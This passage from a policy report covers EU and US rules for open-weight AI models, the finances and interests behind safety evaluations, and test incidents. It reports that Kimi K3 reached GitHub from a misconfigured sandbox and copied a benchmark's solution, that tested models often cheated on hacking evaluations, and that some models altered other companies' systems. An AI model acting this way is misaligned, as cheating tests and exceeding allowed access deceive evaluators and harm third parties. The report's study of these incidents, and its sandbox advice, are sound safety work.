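Training a model that uses 70 billion parameters for each token takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations with 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.26 × 10²⁵ with 30 trillion, which is above it. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model meets the threshold, although 虎嗅网 puts the cut-off at 70 billion parameters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers have two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once they meet the threshold or learn that they have. They can then argue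 that their model is an exception.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to a model, require changes, and in serious cases ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. For an open-weight model, withdrawal could close the developer's service and official download page in the EU, but it couldn't retrieve existing copies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

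Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. In practice, the EU's leverage depends on how much European business a developer could lose. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its software, so Alibaba has more to lose than a laboratory with no European customers.

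The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received a request, but 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) notes that the Commission has not published the full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Moonshot or Z.ai is on it.

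The same article criticizes the Act for excluding models that a developer is still researching and has not put on the market. If an open-weight model were released without warning, the main duties would begin only when its weights could no longer be recalled. A staged release like Kimi K3's avoids this problem, because the hosted service brings the model under the Act before the weights are public. If the AI Office had had its powers in July, it could have asked for access during the eleven days, but it would have had to move much faster than in August, when it took three weeks to send its first requests.

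Under a separate code of practice, developers who sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute. They may skip this if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. They must give evaluators enough time, computing power and information, along with access that can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without that access, evaluators of an open-weight model would have to make this version themselves. Under the code, they may also get training data and earlier test results, which they would otherwise have to do without.

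The code is voluntary, though, and developers can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon and OpenAI, which have both released open weights, have signed it. Meta has not, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories in April 2026, none of them Chinese developers. So the companies behind Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro may have to evaluate their models, but they have not promised to involve outsiders.

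Enforcement also takes staff. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, 38 of them working on AI safety. Evaluators can help by sending the office their findings, since it has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on a model.

### What the United States requires

MacCarthy calls the federal government's safety review voluntary "in name only", because companies that refuse it could face export controls or some other intervention. He finds the apparent exclusion of open-weight models hard to defend. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. If open-weight models are excluded, the government would have reason to review version 1.1, which Meta can still switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta couldn't switch off once its weights were public.

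Congress has not required any such review. Soares reports that US lawmakers have proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let a developer suspend or shut down a model that poses a severe risk. That could work for a hosted service, but anyone who runs the weights could remove the switch. California and Illinois have gone further than the federal government. The second 虎嗅网 article says their laws have begun to cover model training, though the main disclosure duties still apply only when a developer deploys the model.

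MacCarthy wants Congress to require reviews of open and closed models, including those from foreign developers, and to ban any model that doesn't pass from being sold or distributed in the United States. Critics object that people around the world can copy published weights within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that attackers need a platform to download from or a cloud company to run the model, and that the law can reach many of these platforms and companies.

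His reply is convincing for a model that needs 18 expensive processors, but much less so for one that fits on a laptop. A ban would also have drawbacks. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, and argues that banning them would hurt these firms more than it would improve safety.

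### Who pays for the tests, and what they want from them

An evaluator of a closed model depends on its developer for access. Google DeepMind also pays its outside evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anyone who downloads the weights is free of the developer's conditions but has to find the money for the evaluation. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs 18 processors. At $3 an hour each, they would cost about $1,300 a day, or $27,000 for three weeks, not counting salaries and failed runs.

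Many of the organizations that can afford this have an interest in the result. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Cisco sells protection against the attacks it measures. CAISI belongs to the US government, which is competing with China. On the day CAISI published its assessment of Kimi K3, Stan (2026, *White House*) reported that an American official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying the abilities of American models. Nvidia's head disagreed. Chatham House wrote the next day that the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models.

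The findings that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models and had weak safeguards would suit the US government, but that doesn't make either one false. An evaluator's interest in the outcome is more likely to influence which tests it runs and which result it puts first than to change the scores.

Evaluators can reply that they publish their methods and that rivals often reach the same findings. Z.ai, CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute all found GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, which no single country's bias can explain. Critics can also use the published methods to rerun a test, unless the evaluator has withheld its materials.

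Agreement between rivals is weaker evidence when both want the same result. Z.ai could advertise a high hacking score as evidence of a capable model, while an American competitor could cite it as evidence of danger. Agreement on refusals would be stronger evidence, because Z.ai would like to show that its model refuses harmful requests and a competitor would like to show the opposite. A result that goes against the tester's interest is also stronger evidence, such as CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests even after public jailbreaks.

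Evaluators also need legal protection. Testing weights on one's own machine is probably legally safer than attacking a hosted service, whose terms may forbid it, but the evaluator becomes responsible for whatever the model does. 虎嗅网 points out that a person who had done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face would have committed a series of crimes. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly pursue the company, but a university or small non-profit couldn't count on the same treatment. Before giving a model hacking tools, it should establish who would be liable and whether its insurance covers the work.

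### When a model gets outside the test

In August 2026, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had reached outside a test environment. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) gives the most careful account and quotes the firm's own report. Frontier had given the model a hacking exercise in an environment built with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The settings blocked most of the internet but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable. Kimi K3 found this, copied the benchmark from the site and read the solution.

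Other accounts made the event sound more dramatic. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) describes a model breaking out of the British government's sandbox, although an American company had set up the test. According to 凤凰网's *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026), the institute rejected Frontier's account of the software and said users have to configure it for their own needs. The OECD's automated summary, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, classes the event as a hazard because it could have led to harm but did not.

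Frontier's chief executive told Bloomberg that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model". The event is weak evidence for that, since copying an answer takes little hacking skill. Axios reports that every model the UK institute tested also tried to cheat on its hacking evaluations at least some of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests. If each of 41 tasks carried that chance independently, the probability of at least one attempt would be more than 99 per cent. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) relays a better argument from Frontier, that the American models in similar incidents were unreleased or had lowered safeguards, while anyone could download Kimi K3.

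A leak of this kind makes a score worthless as a measure of skill, and a model with hacking tools could do much more harm than looking up an answer. The danger is greater when evaluators have removed the model's refusals, which a good test of an open-weight model requires. Frontier recommends blocking all network access by default, allowing only the connections a task needs, and checking the model's commands and network traffic as well as its answers. Evaluators who have the weights can also disconnect the test machines from the internet, which they can't do when the model runs on someone else's servers.
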